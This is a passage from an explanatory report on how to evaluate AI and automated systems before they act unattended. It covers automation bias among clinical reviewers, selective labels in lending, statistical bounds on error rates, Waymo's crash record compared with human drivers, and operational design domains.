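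Testing a person and a system together can also make the system look worse than it is. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians written cases to diagnose with or without a large language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Written cases favour a model, since somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

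### How often do reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers with automation bias catch fewer errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. These reviewers may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) measured how often a model's wrong predictions misled pathologists, using a randomised crossover trial in which they made diagnoses with and without the model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 of these, or one in ten, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That suggests the pathologists were fairly resistant to automation bias, but it doesn't mean they caught the other 108 errors. The trial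 did not count a reading as harm if the pathologist agreed with the model's mistake but would have made the same one unaided.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure with the same limitation. It counts cases where a person abandoned a correct first judgement because of a wrong output. This isolates automation bias well, but a hospital that wants to know what its reviewers contribute needs the share of all the system's errors that they correct, including errors they would have made themselves.

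Explaining a system's output may not protect reviewers from its errors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the output may work better. In two experiments on legal decisions, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that when the AI was wrong, people judged more accurately before seeing its assessment than after.

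Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Such reviewers would resemble the distrustful one in the table, and a study of them could make a good system look poor.

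### What changes when the reviewer leaves

When review ends, the errors that reviewers used to catch reach patients, borrowers or defendants. In the San Francisco mammography simulation, radiologists had recalled 141 of the 223 women whose cancers Mirai missed at a threshold of 0.20. If Mirai had cleared the images without review, none of the 223 would have been recalled.

People may also behave differently once a system decides alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. They note that this fails if the judge tells a defendant about the recommendation and the defendant then acts differently. The assumption is harder to defend for a system that works unattended, because people have a reason to learn how it decides. Loan applicants might discover which answers lead to approval and change their forms, and there would be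 no loan officer to notice that ten of them list the same employer. The bail trial could not measure this adaptation, because a judge decided every case.

### Outcomes that nobody records

An organisation also loses some of the data it needs to check the system. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, point out that human decisions often determine which outcomes anyone observes. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if a judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them may not hold for the rest.

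D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem when he advised a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for the applicants its loan officers had approved. Suppose that officers decide on 1,000 applications, and the company works out afterwards what an AI system would have done:

| | Officers approve | Officers refuse |
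|---|---|---|
| AI would approve | 500 loans, of which 25 default | 150 applications, outcome unknown |
| AI would refuse | 100 loans, repayment on record | 250 applications, no loan either way |

The AI would make 650 loans. If all 150 extra borrowers repaid, 25 of the 650 would default, or 3.8%. If none of the 150 repaid, the default rate would be 27%. The company could estimate how many of them would repay from similar applicants whom the officers approved, but the officers may have refused people for reasons that aren't in the files, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

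D'Amour explains how far such data can go in comparing the AI with the officers. Each of the 150 applications is a mistake by one or the other, since the AI is wrong if the borrower would default and the officer is wrong if the borrower would repay. If refusing a good borrower costs ℓ times as much as lending to a bad one, the difference in average cost between the AI and the officers lies within a range of width

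(1 + ℓ) × (share of cases that only the AI would approve)

With equal costs, the difference in their error rates could lie anywhere in a range 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 wide, or 30 percentage points. Even a million applications would not narrow that range if the proportions stayed the same.

Differences between human decision-makers can narrow the range of possible estimates. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method uses the more lenient decision-makers, who approve more cases and so reveal more outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine data from both arms of a randomised trial, one with AI advice and one without, to get the narrowest range possible without further assumptions.

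If the company then lets the AI decide alone, the company will learn whether the 150 extra borrowers repay, but it will learn nothing more about the 100 whom only the officers would have approved. For software that clears X-rays, the missing outcomes matter most. If the Danish tool had reported on its own, radiologists would still have read the images it flagged, but nobody would have read the 130 it cleared, ten of which were abnormal. The hospital could have calculated the tool's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity.

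### Can people still take over?

An organisation usually expects its staff to step in if an unattended system fails, but by then they may be out of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI to find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

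The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to the AI's help become less attentive without it. But the study is observational, and other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in about three months rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients were also different. Adjusting for their age and sex did not remove the association with AI, but they may have differed in other ways. The rate fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests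 seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The results with AI are also inconclusive. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

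A prospective Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors, some of whom performed few of the later examinations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided performance, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

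The doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies. Staff who hand a task over to an unattended system stop practicing it, so they could lose more skill than either study suggests.

### Agreement and correctness

While people still review every decision, an organisation can easily count how often they agree with the system. Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals uses such figures, for example. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, partly because reviewers may defer to the system. In the table of four reviewers, the one who signs everything agrees with the system 100% of the time, and the attentive one agrees 90.1% of the time. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, but seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate.

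Reviewers who don't defer to the system may still make the same mistakes. The Danish tool and the hospital's own report missed the same case of pneumonia, so a comparison of the two would have counted the error as agreement. Asking more experts does not always help, because experts can be consistently wrong. For this reason, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes letting models learn from experts' consistent decisions, but only where there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise.

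Sometimes neither the reviewer nor the system has the information needed to get the answer right. In San Francisco, Mirai missed cancers in 82 women whom the radiologists had not recalled either. The two agreed on those images, and only a diagnosis within the following year showed that both were wrong.

A reviewer who judges each case without seeing the system's output can't defer to it, but may still miss the same things. A better test can reveal some of what both missed, as when the Tokyo team used CT scans to check software that read X-rays. Follow-up can reveal what no test showed at the time, but it is slow, and successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

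### Evidence that requires letting the system act

A lender can find out whether the 150 extra borrowers would repay only by lending to some of them. Similarly, an organisation can learn how applicants adapt to an unattended system, or how well staff take over after years without practice, only by letting the system run unattended. If it demands all of this evidence first, it will never grant the authority, however good the system is. Withholding authority also does harm, since creditworthy people go without loans and patients wait weeks for a report.

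Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a cautious rule: a system should replace human judgement only where it would do better even in the worst case consistent with the data. Under this rule, the lender would refuse all 150 applicants, because in the worst case all of them would default. It could instead lend to 30 of them chosen at random, risking at most 30 bad loans. If three defaulted, the default rate among such applicants would probably be between 3% and 26%, whereas before the loans it could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

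A hospital has less reason to experiment in this way, because a patient's illness exists whether or not the hospital acts on it. It can have the software and a doctor judge each case independently, as in a silent trial, and store both answers. If someone establishes the right answers, the hospital can then calculate the software's own error rate. A second doctor who has seen neither answer can check a random sample. The sample should include cases where the software and the first doctor agreed, because any mistakes they share will be among those. To learn how many errors reviewers catch, the hospital also has to record what they decide after seeing the software's output.

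Delayed review comes closer to unattended use. The software's report takes effect at once, and a doctor who has not seen it reads the image within a day or two, soon enough to call the patient back. The hospital sees how the software performs when its decisions take effect, and most of its mistakes do limited harm. This works for a normal X-ray report but not for an antibiotic order, because the patient may have taken the drug before the doctor reviews the order.

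## How many successful cases are enough, and compared with whom?

Suppose a hospital runs a silent trial in which independent doctors check every output and find no errors. The system may still make errors, because an imperfect system can get through a limited number of cases by luck. Statisticians use a simple rule to estimate how high its error rate could be.

### The rule of three

If a system errs on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

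(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in 250 cases, the size of one stage in Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1.2%. A system with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in 250 cases more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 cases without an error, the bound falls to 0.3%. A hospital that wants to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 cases without an error.

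A system that makes an error can still pass the test, but it needs more cases. The bound is about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two, so a system with one error needs about 1,580 cases to reach the same 0.3%.

The hospital also has to count the right cases. If 1% of patients have the condition, 1,000 patients include only about ten cases. A system that catches all ten could still miss up to a quarter of cases in the long run.

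The rule assumes that the cases are independent. If 250 prescription renewals come from 25 patients, and the system treats all of a patient's renewals alike, the hospital has effectively tested only 25 cases, and the bound is 11%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a long enough run without failures lowers the confidence the assessor can justify. This is probably because such a run would also be expected if each test tended to repeat the last result. A few scattered failures can restore confidence because they are evidence against such repetition.

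The hospital must also fix the number of cases in advance. A system that gets 1.2% of cases wrong has a 5% chance of getting 250 in a row right. If a vendor makes ten attempts and reports only the best, the chance that it can report a perfect run rises to 40%.

### Allowing for a different mix of cases

The rule also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same. A hospital can relax this assumption if it can limit how much the mix will change. Let w(*g*) be the share of cases of kind *g* in testing, w′(*g*) their share in use, and e(*g*) the system's error rate on them. Suppose that e(*g*) stays the same and that no kind is more than k times as frequent in use as in testing. Then the error rate in use is

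r′ = Σ w′(*g*) · e(*g*)
 ≤ Σ k · w(*g*) · e(*g*) = k · r

If k is 5, the bound after 1,000 perfect cases rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the bound after 250 rises from 1.2% to 6%. The hospital would need 5,000 perfect cases to get back to 0.3%.

The error rate reaches this limit only if all the errors fall on the kinds of case that have become k times as common. In the earlier example of a weak group that grew from 5% to 30% of cases, k was 6. The tested error rate of 1.95% could have risen to 11.7%, but it rose only to 6.7% because some errors fell on patients outside that group.

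k is hard to know. A hospital doesn't need the right answers to compare how often each kind of case occurs in the test data and among its current patients, but it can only compare the kinds it records. Rare kinds can grow by the largest factor. A group that made up 20% of the test can become at most five times as common, while one that made up 0.1% could become a thousand times as common. Requiring e(*g*) to stay the same also excludes concept shift and changes in equipment, such as a new scanner.

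If a kind of case was absent from testing, w(*g*) is zero, so no value of k can make k times w(*g*) as large as that kind's share in use, and the bound disappears. Suppose a hospital tested a system only on adults, and a tenth of the patients it is used on are children. The system could be wrong about every child, which would make the overall error rate at least 10%, no matter how many adults were tested. Similarly, Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and acknowledges that none of them gets appreciable snowfall, so its record there puts no limit on how often its cars would crash in snow.

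### The limits of proof by testing

When a failure could kill many people, the rule of three requires more testing than anyone could do. The flight-critical parts of an airliner should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. Running a thousand copies of the software at once would still take 3,400 years.

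Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. They found that reliability growth models, which project future failures from how quickly the failure rate fell as programmers fixed faults, also require too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't help either, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently.

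Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

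A past record also supports only a limited forecast. If an assessor initially considers every error rate equally likely, then after n cases without an error, the probability that the next m will also be error-free is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 1,000 perfect cases, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore about one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An organisation that plans to use a system on far more cases than it tested should expect errors even after a perfect test.

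### Adding prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully its developers designed and checked it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes using conservative Bayesian inference to take this knowledge into account, because road testing alone can require an infeasible number of miles.

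Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. But an assessor may only be able to say, "I am 80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the conservative method considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion after the tests.

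In a simple case, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to know whether it is at most some larger rate b. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability θ at exactly ε, so that a good system is as bad as the statement allows. It puts the rest just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n cases without a failure,

confidence that the rate is at most b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

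Here is how many perfect cases the assessor needs to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.3%:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,470 |
| 80% | 778 |
| 90% | 373 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 1,000 successful cases. In a Bayesian calculation, an assessor with strong prior confidence can stop much sooner, while one with weak confidence has to test for longer. The 95% in the rule of three describes how often a bad system would fail the test, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the assessor's confidence in this particular system.

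Much of the final confidence comes from the prior rather than the tests. An assessor who starts at 90% has most of the required confidence before the first test, and critics can object that this starting figure needs its own justification. A large neural network gives few grounds for such confidence, because nobody can inspect it line by line as they would conventional software. The method does at least make the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it.

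Evidence from an earlier version of the system could supply some of the confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, so testing would have to start again after every update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer work that carries evidence over from one version to the next by assuming that the change was an improvement, which itself needs evidence. The 2026 paper also cites studies that identified circumstances where road testing remains infeasible even with the conservative method.

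### How many miles?

Driving offers the best evidence on how these limits work in practice, because automated cars have now driven very long distances and can be compared with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer's cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid injuries and deaths. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

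The rule of three explains the lower end of that range. American drivers have 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that its cars do no worse, a company would need 214 to 273 million miles without a fatal crash.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If automated cars really had 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, they would have about 44 over 5 billion miles, compared with about 55 for human drivers. That difference is barely too large to attribute to chance. If the real improvement were 10%, a company would need about 22 billion miles to show it.

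Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had reached 170.7 million six months earlier, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Kalra and Paddock thought existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to collect enough miles, but they were asking whether a company could do so before releasing its cars to the public. Waymo collected most of its driverless miles by running a taxi service, so those miles could not have been used to justify starting the service.

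Counting more common events reduces the number of miles needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes of any kind instead of deaths. He read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough, which a hundred cars could drive in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal, will remain in driverless cars. But this assumes that the same share of crashes are fatal as with human drivers. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at speed would look much safer by this measure than it is.

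### Matching the human drivers

Robotaxi companies had to tell the US road-safety regulator about almost any contact between their cars and something else, at least until a rule change in 2025, while human drivers often do not report even crashes that injure someone. A direct comparison of the two sets of records would make the robotaxis look far too dangerous. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, compared the two over 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's website applies the same methods to its latest mileage. They involve several adjustments:

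- **Type of crash.** Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which both sets of records identify fairly reliably.
- **Under-reporting.** An estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.
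- **Road type.** The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and counts only passenger vehicles on the human side.
- **Place.** Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.
- **Unit.** Both sides count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and hit one another, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that hits another company's car after 100 miles has the same rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as bad beside a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

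The adjustments can't cover everything. Crashes are more common late at night, for example, but Waymo's data on human mileage are annual averages and don't show when people drive.

### Which outcomes have enough data?

The table below shows the comparison through June 2026. Waymo publishes most of the counts by crash type, and the counts in the first three rows are derived from the percentages and differences it reports.

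| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcycle involved | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Airbag, head-on collision | 13 | 9 | Not significant |

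Even the three serious crashes are enough for a firm statistical conclusion, because human drivers would have had about 58 over that distance. Allowing for chance, the long-run number could be as high as nine, still about 85% fewer than human drivers. However, Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, so the count leaves out any serious crash whose report Waymo is still waiting for.

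Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate count of them. A rough calculation shows why. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study submitted to a journal, counted 4,895 fatal crash involvements over 222 billion miles of human driving in four of Waymo's areas. At that rate, human drivers would have about six in 271 million miles, and Waymo's cars would need to have no more than one for the difference to be significant. Six may be too high a benchmark, because Waymo seems to drive more on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill.

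Koopman wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo, then providing about 50,000 rides a week, might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. The fleet has since grown so much that this timescale is out of date. He also wrote that nobody yet knew Waymo's effect on deaths, and the published data have not settled that question.

### What independent researchers found

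Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation supported by insurers. They read the robotaxi companies' own crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers don't report. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction.

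The method relies on judgement, but the police had been involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers classed as reportable and only 16% of those they rejected, so their judgements were at least sensible.

The results were less clear for individual cities and types of crash. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers, but in San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, and in Austin their rate was 3% higher. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so the true rate could be from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The study also did not establish whether Waymo's cars hit cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's data now cover more than five times the distance and show a clear reduction in cyclist injuries.

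The human benchmark depends heavily on which drivers are included. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may have affected the San Francisco results.

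Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, while those of Teoh and colleagues show 76%. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but there clearly is one. Waymo's overall advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if its benchmark rate for human drivers were more than five times too high.

Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the total for driverless cars, as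 expected if those are the crashes they avoid best.

This evidence does not justify the same confidence in other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes among the driverless cars of Waymo's former competitor Cruise, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published enough mileage data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that companies have no common standard for their safety claims. Waymo, for instance, claims to be "more than 10 times safer" than the average driver, which fits its figures for serious injuries. It would be about three times safer by the IIHS count of all police-reportable crashes.

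### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human averages include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A robotaxi can therefore beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person, who may be the driver it replaces. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a useful baseline but caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

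Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard that Waymo also uses, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Waymo can compare its software with such a driver in simulated conflicts, but not in crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If impairment and distraction caused half of all serious human crashes, removing those crashes would reduce the expected number from 58 to 29, still far more than Waymo's three. The true share is uncertain, and so is the number of impaired or distracted miles that should be removed along with the crashes. Waymo's lead over the average driver is large enough to allow for a stricter standard, but a lead of only 20% would not be.

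Empty cars also lower the injury count. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. The empty cars' crashes caused only property damage in 81% of cases, compared with 55% for the occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

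The figures also pool every software version Waymo has used. Each version has too few crashes for a separate estimate, so a recent update could have made the cars somewhat worse without visibly changing the average. Failures in a fleet are also less independent than those of human drivers, because one faulty update can affect every car on the same day. Waymo uses separate release criteria to approve each new version.

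### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence has a downside if the system is already better than what people use now. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument about driving in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study. They modelled selling automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, versus waiting until they were nearly perfect. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios.

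An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose that human driving kills 40,000 people a year and that automated cars could replace a tenth of that driving. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 400 lives a year. If they become 90% safer in ten years, they will save 3,600 a year. Provided that early release does not delay this improvement, waiting ten years for the safer cars leads to 4,000 more deaths and saves no additional lives later.

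The condition about delay is crucial because a bad crash could turn the public against the technology and hold back the better car. Each year of delay would mean 3,200 more deaths (3,600 minus 400), so a delay of 15 months would cancel the whole benefit of early release. Teoh and colleagues point out that Uber's and Cruise's automated-driving programmes each shut down after one notorious crash. But one company's failure need not stop the others. Waymo continued to expand after Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023.

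The argument also depends on someone knowing that the car is safer. If the car were 10% safer, a company would need about 22 billion miles of driving to show the improvement from fatal crashes, and it would have to release the car to cover that distance. The company might believe the car was saving 400 lives a year when it was causing 400 additional deaths. It could discover the mistake sooner by tracking more frequent outcomes such as injuries, which is a reason to start with few cars.

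Another objection is about consent. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier reproduces the argument that a drug company cannot avoid the rules for clinical trials by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a test, and the people an automated car kills may not be the ones who would have died otherwise. Schneier finds both sides compelling. The comparison with drugs is weaker once a car has a long record of fewer injuries than human drivers, since regulators approve drugs on evidence of that kind.

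Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, also argues that cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. If so, Kalra and Groves compared automated cars with too weak an alternative. Waymo answers that a city can adopt other safety measures as well as robotaxis. Robotaxis could still add traffic, however. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries increased. But a ride that replaces a walk or a bus trip may not replace any car journey.

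The harm done by waiting is now a stronger argument for deploying Waymo's cars than it was for the barely safer cars that Kalra and Groves considered, at least on the kinds of streets where Waymo already has a record. The argument gives little support to a newcomer with a million driverless miles. If the newcomer's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would be expected to have only about four injury crashes over that distance, by Waymo's benchmark. Even if they had only two, the newcomer could not rule out that its cars were more dangerous than the drivers they replaced.

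## How are the conditions in which a system may act defined?

Waymo's crash record covers only the roads, weather and hours in which its cars have driven. A company that wants such a record to justify unattended driving has to write down those conditions, called the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and keep its cars within them. SAE International's driving-automation standard, *J3016* (2016), defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed a system or feature. These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

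ISO 34503, a standard from ISO (2023), gives developers a common set of attributes for writing an ODD. *Scenery* covers fixed surroundings such as roads and junctions. *Environmental conditions* include weather, light and radio connections. *Dynamic elements* are moving objects, including the vehicle itself. Here is a short invented ODD for a driverless shuttle:

| Part | Limits |
|---|---|
| Scenery | A mapped 3 km loop between a railway station and a hospital; speed limit up to 30 km/h; slopes up to 8%; priority junctions and one junction with traffic lights |
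| Environmental conditions | Daylight; visibility of at least 100 m; rain up to 5 mm per hour; air temperature of at least 3°C; no water on the road deeper than 3 cm |
| Moving objects | Cars, lorries, buses, bicycles and pedestrians; the shuttle itself at up to 25 km/h, or 15 km/h in rain |
| Anything not listed | Outside the domain |

Even measurable limits can be ambiguous. If 3 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and then stops, the rate is 18 mm per hour during the shower but 3 mm per hour averaged over the whole hour. The table does not specify an averaging period, so it is unclear whether the shuttle is inside its domain.

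Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights at a junction and a police officer directs traffic by hand. The junction still has traffic lights and the officer is a pedestrian, so the situation fits the listed conditions, although the designers probably never meant to include it. Writing "working traffic lights" would have excluded it.

The last row clearly excludes a horse and rider from the domain. But the shuttle can apply that limit only if it detects that the horse is something unlisted, and software can misclassify an unfamiliar object as a familiar one.

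### Design, evidence and deployment

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a vehicle is designed for, but the vehicle's route may include others. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, therefore calls for a second description, the target operating domain (TOD), which covers the conditions in which the vehicle will actually operate. The TOD has to name the individual roads, because hazards such as blind bends occur at particular places.

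An organisation can justify letting the shuttle drive itself only in conditions that its makers designed it for and tested it in. The TOD determines which of those conditions matter.

| Condition | Designed for | Tested | Occurs on the route | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | Yes | Yes | Yes | The shuttle may drive itself |
| Lorries | Yes | No | Yes | It may not until someone tests it |
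| Snow | No | No | Yes | It stays in the depot |
| 8% slope | Yes | Yes | No | The evidence goes unused |

HORIBA MIRA wants much of the testing to take place on the route where the vehicle will operate. In its example, a company could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then get approval for Milton Keynes. This requirement suits a shuttle with one loop better than a taxi service that covers whole cities, where nobody can test every street. Still, in the insurers' study, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, so a good record in one city does not establish how well a car will drive in another.

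### Leaving the domain

Conditions can change during a journey, for example when rain starts. Under guidance from the University of York, developers must show that a vehicle operates safely within the conditions defined for it, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a person or by achieving a *minimal risk condition*. J3016 defines this as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

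What happens when a car reaches the limits of its driving system's domain depends on the level of automation. J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system drives but can ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, has to stop the car by itself. Level 5 has no domain limits.

If a person needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 m in that time, and the shuttle at 25 km/h travels about 70 m. The system therefore has to detect the limit of its operating conditions before reaching it, which is easy at the edge of a map but hard when a downpour starts suddenly.

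A system that detects a problem must also respond to it correctly. In May 2026 Waymo recalled software because its cars, after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable on a faster road, could slow down but not stop, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

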